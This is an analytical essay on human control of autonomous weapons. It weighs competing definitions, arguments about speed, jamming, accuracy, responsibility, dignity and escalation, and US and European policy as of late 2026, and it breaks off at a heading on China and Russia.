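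| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Level 4 if the code works in time, otherwise level 5 | Level 4: could pass against missiles, fails against crewed aircraft | Passes at level 1 | Fails: level 5 |
| Red Cross | Fails if entering the code takes longer than the attack | Could pass against missiles, doubtful where airliners fly | Passes, because a person chose the target | Fails: no supervision and no way to switch it off |

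The missile passes under all five definitions although nobody can stop it, so none of them requires an override for every weapon. The loitering munition does worst, but engineers could easily change its result by programming it to break off and destroy itself harmlessly when the link fails. The operator would still be locked out, but the munition would no longer choose targets. For the locked control, most of the answers depend on whether the operator needs three seconds or thirty, and none of the definitions specifies a time.

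Rules based on the type of target protect people only as far as the machine can recognise the target, so they cannot replace Article 36's requirement of accurate information. Amoroso and Tamburrini would let a Patriot battery fire at incoming missiles unless a human vetoes it, but not at aircraft with people in them. However, before both of its mistaken attacks in 2003, Patriot reported a missile, so the rule for missiles would have applied.

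### The charge of vagueness

Many critics say that "meaningful" is too vague to regulate anything. Holland Michel points out that for campaigners, meaningful control can mean a hand on the trigger, while for others it can include an engineer who wrote part of the targeting code years earlier. He thinks governments have argued over the word for so long that it now means less than it did. Kakko reproduces a list of the terms in use at the Geneva talks in 2018. It has six qualifiers, from "substantive" to "minimum level of", and eight words for the human role, from "participation" to "decision", which combine to make 48 possible phrases.

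Article 36 replies that the word "meaningful" was meant only to show that a definition was still needed. "Appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would leave open the same question of what the human has to do. Amoroso and Tamburrini see the ambiguity as an advantage, because it gave governments with opposed views something to discuss. According to Roff, Moyes said privately that meaningful human control was a "political concept", intended to bring states to the negotiating table.

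This is a good answer to anyone who wants a different adjective, because the law of armed conflict also relies on words such as "excessive" and "feasible", which armies have learned to apply. But it was a better excuse for leaving the term undefined in 2016 than it is ten years later, when governments still have not agreed on what should replace the placeholder. They have plenty of material for a definition. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* organises it under five headings: awareness, the choice of weapon, control of the context, predictability and accountability. Governments could also write limits on time and area into a treaty, in minutes and square kilometres, without using the word "meaningful".

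### Ordinary weapons

Roff and Wood both argue that some versions of the standard demand more control than armies require over ordinary weapons. Roff writes that nobody has physical control of a weapon after its release, whether a stone from a sling or a nuclear missile. She says that the concept concerns the rules and processes by which people govern the use of force, and that she and Moyes never meant physical control. She finds it perverse to prefer an unguided mortar to a more accurate autonomous weapon merely because a person fires the mortar. Wood adds that soldiers control their guns and grenades even though wind can push a bullet off course and the thrower cannot direct a grenade's fragments.

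Wood accuses Article 36 and Human Rights Watch of using "meaningful human control" as "a ban in disguise". He says that requiring direct human control of every individual attack would rule out anti-missile systems that armies have used for decades, and perhaps any shell that scatters several warheads.

Wood has some evidence about their aims. Article 36 (2015) told the Geneva talks that it would be very difficult to show meaningful human control over fully autonomous systems. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) uses the term to mean control over selecting and engaging targets, and Wood quotes the organisation as saying that only a ban can guarantee such control. But he overstates how strict Article 36's conditions are. The group's 2016 paper allows several strikes within one attack, so it does not treat each warhead as a separate attack,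 and it accepts some uncertainty about the effects of any weapon.

The comparison with ordinary weapons also leaves out how long they act. If a shell is in the air for 30 seconds, a munition that can search for nine hours has more than a thousand times as long for the situation to change. Mines, one of Wood's own examples, are the ordinary weapons that do wait for their targets. States have written special rules for mines, and many have banned anti-personnel mines. Asking for extra control over a weapon that waits and searches is therefore consistent with how states treat mines.

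### Embedded judgment and mindful control

Some critics want to replace the phrase. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* criticizes the debate for concentrating on the operator, who may have the least control of anyone. The essay divides human judgment among three groups. Developers choose the training data and design the screen, commanders decide where and for how long to use the weapon, and operators guide it, observe it and end its attacks. The essay recommends that governments specify who exercises which judgment and when, instead of promising human control in general. It also recommends involving lawyers from the start, because a system trained on unrepresentative data may misidentify civilians.

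This is useful advice, and it fits the cases where bad design left the crew little chance, but it isn't much of an alternative to the older phrase. Article 36's *Human control and autonomous weapons* already called for control before, during and after the use of a weapon, and insisted that it apply to attacks at the lowest tactical level. Without that requirement, a government could cite its engineers' careful judgments as proof that it controlled a strike nobody could stop. The engineers of Voskhod 2 had built their judgment into a safety circuit, but when the orientation system failed, the circuit blocked the automatic retrofire, and the crew had to orient the capsule and fire the retrorocket by hand. Developers can foresee kinds of situations, but they cannot know who will be standing beside a given radar at the time of a strike.

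Holland Michel prefers "mindful" human control. He complains that a user can meet the usual standard just by having a stop switch, even if they never think about it. A mindful user is present, conscious and undistracted, and notices when tiredness, stress or prejudice may be affecting a decision. The weapon's software can help by making the user stop and think. For instance, it could require the user to check other sources for civilians near the target before it accepts an approval. After an accident, investigators could ask whether the user had been attentive, had trusted the machine uncritically or had dismissed it blindly.

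The required check is a practical proposal, and it might have helped at Minab. As a general standard, though, mindfulness puts most of the burden on the person at the screen, and the vigilance experiments showed that attention soon fades. Attention also can't make up for missing information. The crew that shot down the Tornado lacked the codes and communications that could have exposed the error, and nothing suggests they were distracted.

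## Arguments for and against taking the human out of the loop

The rival definitions all assume that people should control weapons, but disagree about how. The case for removing the human starts with battles in which that control seems to do more harm than good: a missile arrives before the operator can react, the enemy jams the operator's link to the weapon, or a frightened soldier shoots the wrong person. Several arguments on both sides apply to a gun that shoots at missiles but not to a drone that hunts people, or the reverse.

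### Speed

The argument from speed has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some threats arrive faster than a person can judge them.
2. A weapon that waits for a person's approval then fires too late.
3. Firing too late costs lives that an automatic weapon would have saved.
4. Therefore the weapon should be able to fire without approval.

All three premises are true for defence against missiles. In the earlier calculation, a missile flying at 900 metres per second left the operator no time. Horowitz told Schneider, in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, that about 40 armed forces have deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s, giving Phalanx as his example.

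The need for speed only justifies moving the human from in the loop, where they must approve each shot, to on the loop, where they can veto it. A veto doesn't slow the weapon down, because it can fire without waiting for the operator. If an incoming missile leaves no time to think, the veto is useless but does no harm. To justify removing it, someone would have to show that operators cancel more correct shots than mistaken ones.

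The premises are much weaker for attacks on people. An attacker usually chooses when to strike, and a drone that has found a group of soldiers can often circle while someone checks the image. Seconds do matter in a firefight, but a delay may mean losing only the robot, although it could also endanger infantry who depend on the robot for cover.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, opposes these weapons but describes a different pressure to adopt them. Once one country has machines that fire without human approval, machines that must wait for approval will lose to them, so every country will have a strong incentive to follow. This prediction is plausible, but it justifies removing the human only if governments cannot agree to hold back together.

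### Jamming and the evidence from Ukraine

A weapon that needs a link to its operator fails when an enemy cuts that link. Supporters of autonomy conclude that an army facing heavy jamming needs weapons that can finish an attack on their own. Most of the evidence comes from Ukraine, mainly from Ukrainian sources.

Some drones use software that locks on to the image of a target in the camera and keeps the drone flying towards it after the pilot loses contact. Pavlov and Hunder (2025), in *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, quote a Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex on a 20-kilometre strike against what looked like a Russian tank. Without the software, he said, "we simply could not hit it". Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment, says in El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* that operators often lose the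 signal just before impact. Jamming can cause this, and so can a steep dive. The Hornet, an American-made attack drone, is linked to its operator through a Starlink satellite terminal, and diving steeply can turn its antenna away from the satellites.

AI guidance has spread quickly. According to Trench Art, small short-range drones got it on a large scale in 2025 and longer-range ones in 2026. A defence source told Rozouvan (2026) that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in strikes on Russia in three months, most of them with AI guidance. This claim comes from one anonymous source, but it is consistent with the rest of the evidence.

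In nearly all of these cases a person still picks the target. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a French study that draws heavily on interviews in Ukraine, compares the software to an autopilot that takes over for the last few hundred metres. Ukraine's defence ministry describes a similar handover for its long-range drones in *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (Euromaidan Press, 2026). In March 2025, CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reported that the systems typically did not find, select and engage targets by themselves.

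The operator's choices aren't always clearly separate from the software's. Mex said that if he marks a point while approaching a car from two or three kilometres away, the software adjusts to the car, because its developers have trained it to recognise cars and motorcycles. In that case, the software selects the object after he has chosen roughly where to strike.

A strike on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 apparently went further. Kramer (2026), in the *New York Times*, reported that a small Russian drone tried to steer towards a petrol station, hit a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men. Ukrainian investigators believe the drone, a Molniya, was programmed to fly to the station and then choose its own target there, probably propane tanks. Meduza's summary, *NYT* (2026), lists their evidence. The drones in the attack had cameras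 but no antennas for an operator, and they sent no radio signals. Investigators found cheap Nvidia computers in them and said the unencrypted memory held images of the terrain and code showing what the drones had been trained to attack.

The code matters most because a drone without an antenna might simply be following a programmed route, as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out. The reporters saw two other drones with the Nvidia computers, but the account of the code comes from the Ukrainians. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, said that if the findings are right, this is the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. Ukraine may have used a similar weapon earlier. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports a Ukrainian manufacturer's claim that ten drones killed two Russian soldiers in a one-off test two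 years before. The manufacturer said the drones were sent towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy whatever they met.

| Case | Who chose the object to attack | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian drones with target lock | The pilot, before losing the link | Ukrainian pilots and officials |
| Most Hornet strikes | The operator, according to Zhluktenko; the drone can also detect targets itself | A Ukrainian analyst; one defence source on the numbers |
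| Molniya at Zaporizhzhia | The drone, at a place that people had chosen | Ukrainian investigators |
| Ten drones near Bakhmut | The drones | Their manufacturer |

The evidence for the premise about jamming is therefore strong, but it mostly supports letting a machine finish an attack on a target a person has picked. Another remedy is to protect the link. Kostiuk and colleagues describe drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect, though Horowitz notes that somebody may cut the cable. Neither remedy works against a moving target far behind the front if the link fails before anyone has seen the target. In that case, the argument does favour letting the machine choose. The alternative is to program the drone to break off and accept that some targets will escape.

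Jamming can also leave civilians worse off. After an attack on Kyiv on 2 December 2026, Ukrainian presidential adviser Serhii Beskrestnov said the city's defences now block satellite navigation and radio control, so Russia's Shahed drones fly under autonomous guidance and hit the city practically "at random" (UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*). By his account, Ukraine had locked out the Russian operators without stopping the attack. He did not explain whether the drones recognise targets or only navigate on their own.

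### Accuracy

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued since the 2000s that machines could obey the laws of war better than soldiers. People under fire shoot the wrong targets because they are afraid, angry or exhausted, or because they see what they expect to see. One of Arkin's examples was the crew of the *Vincennes*. A machine has no emotions and need not protect itself, so it can wait until it is sure. It may also have better sensors. Arkin concluded that a well-designed robot could in time harm fewer civilians. He was describing a goal for research, and he rightly compared robots with real soldiers instead of ideal ones.

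His premise about people is plainly true, but a machine without emotions can still be wrong, as the Patriot computer was when it classified a Tornado as a missile. In UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026), the American analyst Rob Lee says that the automatic target recognition in Russian drones still makes a significant number of errors. Horowitz points out that guided weapons are far more accurate than the area bombing of the Second World War, and that armies have the strongest interest in reliable weapons because their soldiers' lives depend on them. He is right that guided weapons are better at hitting the point of aim, but at Minab missiles hit a school because people had the wrong record of what the building was. An army's interest in reliability also doesn't protect civilians when the army intends to hit a petrol station.

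How much accuracy is enough depends on who is in the area. Suppose that a machine classifies 99 per cent of fighters and 99 per cent of civilians correctly, and that it attacks everyone it classifies as a fighter:

**civilians attacked = civilians present × share the machine mistakes for fighters**

An autonomous weapon that correctly identifies 99% of fighters and 99% of civilians would attack about 10 of each in a street with 10 fighters and 990 civilians. In a trench with 90 fighters and 10 civilians, it would attack about 89 fighters and probably no civilians. The weapon is equally accurate in both places, but about half the people it attacks in the street are civilians because civilians far outnumber fighters there.

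A soldier who mistakes 5 per cent of civilians for fighters would wrongly attack about 50 people in the same street, so on these figures Arkin's robot is much better. But adding the less accurate soldier can still make the robot safer. If both must agree before an attack, and they make their mistakes independently, the expected number of civilians attacked falls to 0.5, while more than nine of the ten fighters are still hit. The benefit disappears if the soldier only repeats what the screen shows, and getting two judgements takes time, which a ship under missile attack may not have.

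### A mistaken shooting in Afghanistan

Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, published by the Modern War Institute at West Point, draws on his own mistake to argue for human judgment. In August 2009 he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers through the mountains of Khowst, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they fired at the wrong location, wounding two Rangers. A ricochet nearly blinded one of them. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

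The story is awkward evidence for his conclusion, because an experienced officer with good men, air support and radios used the judgment he wants to keep, and it failed. A machine given the same reports would probably have made the same mistake, since they all pointed the same way, so it would have done no better or worse than Ramos. He admits that software which combined sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. That software would have needed some information from outside those reports, such as the position of his own men.

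His better argument is that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean or in controlled airspace, where there is little they could misidentify, but that a street is different. A child crouching by the road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and he thinks telling these apart takes an understanding of intentions that no amount of data will supply. One shooting on a mountain can't establish that general claim about machines. The shooting does show that somebody knew at once that he had made the decision, and said so, and it supports giving that person a machine that can produce a different assessment from his own.

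### Situations that nobody foresaw

Engineers can test a weapon only in situations they have thought of, and war produces others, partly because the enemy tries to create them. If the weapon makes a mistake in one of these situations and nobody can stop it, it will carry out the mistake in full. Critics conclude that an army should not use a weapon it cannot stop unless it can limit the situations the weapon will face.

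The Zaporizhzhia drone may be an example. It never reached the tanks, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) and the other accounts, apparently because it couldn't get round a building in its way. A Ukrainian specialist in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warns that a drone flying 200 kilometres on its own could mistakenly attack friendly troops or civilians, and expects operators to remain necessary for some years. Kostiuk and colleagues report that ground robots are even harder to automate, because fighting keeps changing the terrain that developers would have to train them on.

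People also do unforeseeable things, but other soldiers usually don't repeat one soldier's misjudgement, whereas a software fault is present in every copy. If 1,000 drones share a program that mistakes a certain farm vehicle for a rocket launcher, they will all make that mistake until someone finds and fixes the fault, and an enemy who finds it first can exploit it.

The premise that designers cannot foresee every situation a weapon will meet is weaker for missile defence, because few harmless objects fly like a ballistic missile and the weapon stays where its crew put it. Even so, Patriot's designers did not expect radar interference to create a false track that would draw an interceptor towards a Navy pilot.

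### Whether existing law is enough

Horowitz defends autonomous weapons partly on legal grounds, arguing that international humanitarian law already binds the people who plan and order attacks, whatever weapon they use. A commander who cannot use a weapon lawfully in some place must not use it there, so on this view governments need no separate rule that keeps a human in the loop. In the JURIST commentary *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*, the British lawyer Elliot Winter quotes Tim McFarland's similar view that no rule of humanitarian law necessarily excludes "a degree of reliance on machines". Winter himself wants supervision throughout, with a power to intervene, and says that most scholars and diplomats favour close human supervision.

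McFarland is probably right about the text of the law, since armies have used homing missiles and mines under it for decades. But the duties apply to people, who need facts to carry them out. If nobody is watching and the weapon cannot recognise a school, the duty to cancel the attack still exists, but nobody can carry it out.

Horowitz's own example is a missile that homes on radars. Nobody supervises it after launch, and he remarks that the radar might be on top of a school or a hospital. The law lets a commander accept some uncertainty about this, but it doesn't set a fixed time after which the last check is too old. Horowitz's argument also depends on believing that the Pentagon will follow the law. Anyone who doubts that an army will follow the law will want a limit that engineers can build in and inspectors can check.

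Winter adds that the law may fail to prevent some attacks it forbids. Palestine warned in a 2023 submission to the Geneva talks that a system might treat every man of military age as a combatant. Attacking people on that basis is already illegal, but a commander may do so unknowingly if the pattern is hidden in the training data.

### Who answers for the killing

Sparrow asks his readers to imagine an aircraft, run by an advanced artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. It hasn't malfunctioned or misidentified them. It has reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. If a person had done this, it would be a war crime. Sparrow argues as follows:

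1. A war can be just only if people can hold someone responsible for the deaths in it.
2. The programmers are not responsible if they warned of the risk, or if the machine has learned to make choices they could not predict.
3. The commander is not responsible, because the orders did not determine what the machine chose.
4. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can punish something that cannot suffer.
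5. Therefore it is wrong to use such machines in war.

In "Killer Robots" (2007), Robert Sparrow compares autonomous weapons with child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commander's control but don't understand enough to be held responsible for what they do. An army can still blame the commander, but then it risks punishing an officer for something they could not control.

Sparrow's argument is about machines that form their own goals. He writes that existing weapons leave no gap in responsibility, since an officer who fires long-range artillery accepts that some shells will miss. If the investigators are right, the Zaporizhzhia drone did not form its own goals, so there is no gap in that case either. Whoever sent explosives to a petrol station in a city is responsible for doing so, whichever tank the drone was searching for.

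Robillard's *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017) attacks the argument in principle. In *What the present debate about autonomous weapons is getting wrong* (Oxford Uehiro Centre, 2017), he summarises his view that there are no killer robots, "just us". If the machine is not an agent, the people who built and sent it are responsible for what it does. The philosopher Tom Simpson gives a more practical answer on the website of Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, arguing that regulation can create the missing responsibility. For instance, a law could make the officer who activates a weapon answerable for everything it attacks within a set area and time.

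Whether that closes the gap depends on what responsibility is. Oimann and Tollon (2024) think the two sides often talk past each other because they don't spell out their assumptions about this. If an officer must have controlled an act to be fairly blamed for it, Simpson's law only provides someone to punish. If responsibility comes from roles that people accept, the law does make the officer responsible. Ramos took responsibility for shots that other men fired, and few soldiers would find that strange. But he had authorised those shots minutes earlier, whereas an officer whose weapon chooses a target nine hours after launch has authorised something much vaguer.

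The gap is therefore a good reason to limit how much one activation can cover, but it only weakly supports a ban on present weapons. Keeping a human in the loop doesn't automatically close the gap. Sparrow noted in 2007 that a pilot who fires on an icon supplied by a computer may not really have made the decision. The same doubt applies to an officer who approves a machine's list.

### Dignity

Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, helped to make dignity central to the debate in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council. The argument is that every person has a worth that anyone who takes a life must recognise. A machine cannot recognise it, because it only sorts objects into classes. So on this view, letting a machine decide that someone will die is wrong even if the target is lawful and the aim is perfect.

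Sparrow writes that if nobody accepts responsibility for an enemy's death, the enemy has been treated like vermin, and that the dead person's relatives are owed an answer about who decided on the killing and why.

The usual objection is that ordinary war fails the same test. A gunner who shells a trench knows nothing about the men in it, and a landmine cannot think. Sparrow accepts the comparison with mines and treats it as an objection to mines. For artillery, one can reply that somebody at least judged that there were soldiers in the trench at the time. But then the argument is about the judgement behind each attack. It also applies to a person who spends 20 seconds approving each name, because a human in the loop who never thinks about the target gives the victim little recognition.

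The argument from dignity is strongest where a soldier might spare someone. A person can notice that an enemy is wounded, or is trying to surrender in a way that no designer anticipated, and can decide not to shoot even when shooting would be lawful. The argument does not apply to a gun that destroys missiles, such as Phalanx, because the target is not a person. Someone persuaded by it can therefore accept Phalanx and still oppose weapons that search for people.

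### Escalation between automatic systems

Two opposing automatic systems may also start a fight that neither government wants. Each reacts to the other, and neither side's engineers know the rules the other side's system follows. If both react faster than people can follow, a false alarm can grow into a battle before anyone stops it.

How fast it grows depends on how strongly each side answers:

**shots in the nth reply = (shots fired for each shot received)ⁿ**

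Suppose one system fires a single shot by mistake, and each side answers every shot with two, half a second later. The tenth reply comes after five seconds and consists of 1,024 shots, if the launchers have that many. The exchange continues without growing if each side fires only one shot for each it receives, and dies out if each fires only one for every two.

No well-documented case exists of two autonomous weapons drawing each other into an exchange of fire, so the argument rests on reasoning about how they would interact. The war in Ukraine is a poor test, because both sides were already fighting when they introduced these weapons. The danger is greatest in a crisis, when two forces face each other and neither has decided to attack. In 2003, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 and the pilot fired on it, which was the first step of such an exchange. His response shows that having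 a person in the loop does not guarantee restraint, but the battery did not fire back.

The seconds a person needs to approve a shot are a handicap in battle, but they protect against mistakes in a crisis because they leave time for doubt, as Stanislav Petrov had. If Sparrow is right that each country will copy the fastest, removing human approval to gain speed would end that protection on both sides.

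Missile defence again differs from attack. A gun that shoots only at incoming missiles gives the other side no reason to retaliate unless it hits a crewed aircraft, but a strike on the launcher does give them a reason. A navy could therefore let its guns fire at missiles automatically but require an officer's approval before firing back at the ship or battery that launched them.

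## What national policies and the Geneva talks require

At the end of 2026, no treaty specifically requires a person to approve an autonomous weapon's attacks or to be able to stop them. Several governments have policies or pledges that go further. Such rules can require a person to approve an attack, to be able to stop it, or to exercise judgment earlier, when people design the weapon or plan its use. A government can also leave the human role to the general law of armed conflict. The United States has published an unusually detailed policy, most of which concerns judgment at the earlier stage.

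### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Directive 3000.09 requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Department of Defense does not define "appropriate". The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), a post on a West Point law blog, explains that American officials want the level to vary with the weapon, the mission and the surroundings. For example, it says a counter-drone defence in a dangerous area may need less real-time human input than a loitering munition in a city.

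The judgment can come well before the attack. When senior officials review a new weapon, they check that its design allows human judgment in planning as well as in use. An officer who studies an area, sets the limits of a search and launches a munition could therefore satisfy the directive without seeing the target. This standard is close to the one Horowitz and Scharre proposed, and it also leaves unclear how much one decision can cover.

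Other requirements are easier to check. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an opponent who adapts to it. Its screens must show the system's state and make clear which actions the operator performs and which the machine does. The armed services must certify that they have trained the operators in what the system can do. If the Army had met these requirements in 2003, Patriot crews would have known more about their system's errors, and the tactical director might have seen that his batteries were in automatic mode.

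### Stopping an attack and losing the link

The directive's most specific limit is that a weapon must complete its engagements within a period and an area that match what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing.

Suppose an officer sends an approved loitering munition to search ten square kilometres for 30 minutes, and jamming cuts its link after five. The directive allows the munition to keep attacking inside the area for the remaining 25 minutes, because that is what the officer intended, even though the officer is locked out. When the 30 minutes are over, it must break off, because it can't receive further instructions. The directive doesn't set a maximum period, so the officer could have chosen nine hours.

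The 2012 version of the directive prohibited a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform from selecting new targets by itself if it lost contact with its operator. The 2023 version has no such rule, but under its definitions, a weapon designed to pick its own targets after losing contact would have an autonomous mode and would need review as an autonomous weapon. The directive mentions jamming and poor communications only in a list of possible causes of failure. Designers must make failures less likely and less harmful, but the directive adds that they need not achieve the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets".

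The directive requires only operator-supervised weapons to give operators the means to end an engagement, though all the weapons it covers need clear procedures for switching functions on and off. This is narrower than the Lieber Institute's reading. Its post says the directive means in practice that commanders and operators must be able to intervene in a system and override it. The directive also repeats the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which call for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour. It sets no time limit for any of this, so a switch that takes effect only after the attack is over would arguably comply.

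### The senior review

Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces put them into use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times, joined by the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before use. They check the design, the test results, the training and a legal review. A weapon needs a new review if its software, targets or surroundings change substantially. For example, if the officials had approved a munition for attacking radars in a desert, the Army would need a new review before using it against vehicles in a city.

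Four kinds of weapon are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people in them by attacking objects, when the attack is too fast or too large for people to handle;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels by attacking objects;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, as some electronic jammers do.

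These exemptions depend on how the military intends to use the weapon. A Patriot battery meant to intercept missiles could qualify even though its computer sometimes mistakes an aircraft for a missile. The exemption therefore covers the kind of weapon with the worst record of such accidents, though it does require an operator who can intervene.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the whole review in cases of urgent military need. Nobody outside the government can tell how often the review has stopped a weapon. According to a 2019 congressional research report cited by Human Rights Watch, no weapon was known to have gone through the review. In January 2023 a Pentagon official told campaigners that he could not comment on individual systems.

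### The order to revise the directive

In a memorandum on AI in national security dated 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* summarises the memorandum. The deadline was 3 September, but by early December the Pentagon had apparently not published a revision, so the 2023 text is the latest public version.

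The memorandum asks for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It also calls for contract terms that prevent any company from disabling, degrading or substantially changing a system the military relies on. These terms protect officers from being locked out by a supplier in the middle of an operation, but they also prevent a supplier who discovers a dangerous fault from switching the system off without the government's agreement.

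The government was already in a dispute with Anthropic, whose Claude model the Pentagon used in its operations against Iran. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that the company wanted its contract to rule out fully autonomous weapons and the surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the Pentagon be able to use Claude in any way it considered lawful. Trump tried to stop all federal agencies from using Claude, Hegseth moved to label the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

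Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. Hegseth's formula does not guarantee this, because American policy permits autonomous weapons that pass review. His side argues that elected governments, not their suppliers, should decide how armies fight. That principle is reasonable, but it does little to address the concern about reliability. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon refers to existing policy on human control, according to the Lieber Institute, so its protection may depend on whether that policy changes.

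### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

Two months before the memorandum, the Pentagon approved a new edition of its doctrine on targeting, which covers how American forces decide what to attack. It did not publish the document, and the newest public edition dates from 2018, but a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV quotes parts of the new text. According to the doctrine, a human currently starts each action and is "in the loop". A new chapter on the future forecasts "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put the human on the loop. The chapter adds that the speed of war and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

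Asked about this, a Pentagon official replied that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets. This doesn't strictly contradict the chapter, because the official was describing the present and the chapter describes a possible future. But the reply is a statement to the press, not a rule, and "critical" and "AI technologies" are both imprecise. Phalanx in automatic mode selects and shoots at targets without anyone's approval, so the reply can be true only if Phalanx does not count as AI.

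The doctrine also warns staff not to rely too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and it holds commanders responsible for obeying the law of war whatever tools they use. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI but does not supply them. The new edition has more on preventing civilian harm. It appeared weeks after the Pentagon announced its investigation of the Minab strike, though a spokesperson attributed the changes to a process that had taken several years.

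### Ten projects and a new command

In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, published a rare look at how the Pentagon applies its own AI guidelines. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story, describes the audit. The auditors surveyed ten officials, each working on a different weapon or tool that uses AI, for instance to identify targets or process surveillance. They asked about six principles from a 2021 Pentagon memo, including oversight, verification and real-time monitoring.

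| Survey question or staffing figure | Result |
|---|---|
| Officials whose teams had identified risks in operational use | 6 of 10 |
| Officials who reported that project requirements were not aligned with the principles | 4 of 10 |
| Officials who did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the project after deployment | 3 of 10 |
| Posts filled in the office that teaches the principles, February 2026 | 3 of 10 |

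Finding risks is part of a project team's job, so the first figure is not a bad sign in itself. The answers about monitoring are more worrying. Directive 3000.09 requires a monitoring plan before anyone uses an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval, and a software fault that appears only in battle will go unnoticed if nobody is looking for it. However, the auditors covered ten of more than 300 projects, some of the ten were at an early stage, and most teams had taken at least first steps towards following the principles. Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, also pointed out that the principles come from a memo, not a binding instruction.

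The auditors recommended that the Pentagon clarify the responsibilities of the office that oversees AI and fix its staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed but had done neither by 22 October, and the auditors found that it was unlikely to fill the empty posts. In January, Hegseth had said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

Hegseth's largest plan for moving faster is an Autonomous Warfare Command, which he announced on 30 September. It would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports on a 30 November memo that sets targets of a nominee for commander by 7 January and a first working capability by 1 October 2027. The mission statement she quotes is about building cheap uncrewed systems quickly and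 "winning the cost exchange", and does not mention human judgment.

The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says that the president can create the command under existing law, as Trump did with Space Command in 2019. This is probably more accurate than Vincent's statement that Congress must authorise it. The Senate would still have to confirm the commander, and the special budget powers that Hegseth wants may need legislation. A Senate defence bill proposes a similar command. Directive 3000.09 applies to every combatant command, so it would bind this one unless the revised text provides otherwise. But the command's success will depend on how fast it delivers drones, which will put pressure on the officials who review them.

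### European governments

The European Union holds that humans must make decisions about lethal force, control the weapons they use and remain accountable. But defence is mainly a national matter, and the Lieber Institute's *Unity in Principle, Variation in Practice* (2026) describes considerable differences between member states despite this common position. The EU's general law on AI excludes military systems. The EU's strictest tool is funding, because the European Defence Fund pays only for projects that keep meaningful human control over lethal decisions.

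Germany and France have promoted a "two-tier" treaty since 2021. It would prohibit weapons that nobody can use lawfully and regulate all others with autonomous functions. Germany adds that humans must make life-and-death decisions. France would ban "fully autonomous" lethal weapons, meaning those completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. It would allow "partially autonomous" ones if people exercise enough control throughout the weapon's life, including when they program it. A French commander might therefore count a programmer's work as part of the control of an attack that nobody can stop.

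Britain told the UN that it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any. It defines these as weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human involvement" or outside human responsibility. The promise would therefore not cover a weapon that nobody supervises after launch if careful planning counts as appropriate involvement in that context. Britain also did not join a September 2025 statement in which France, Germany and 37 other countries said they were ready to negotiate on the existing draft.

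### China and Russia

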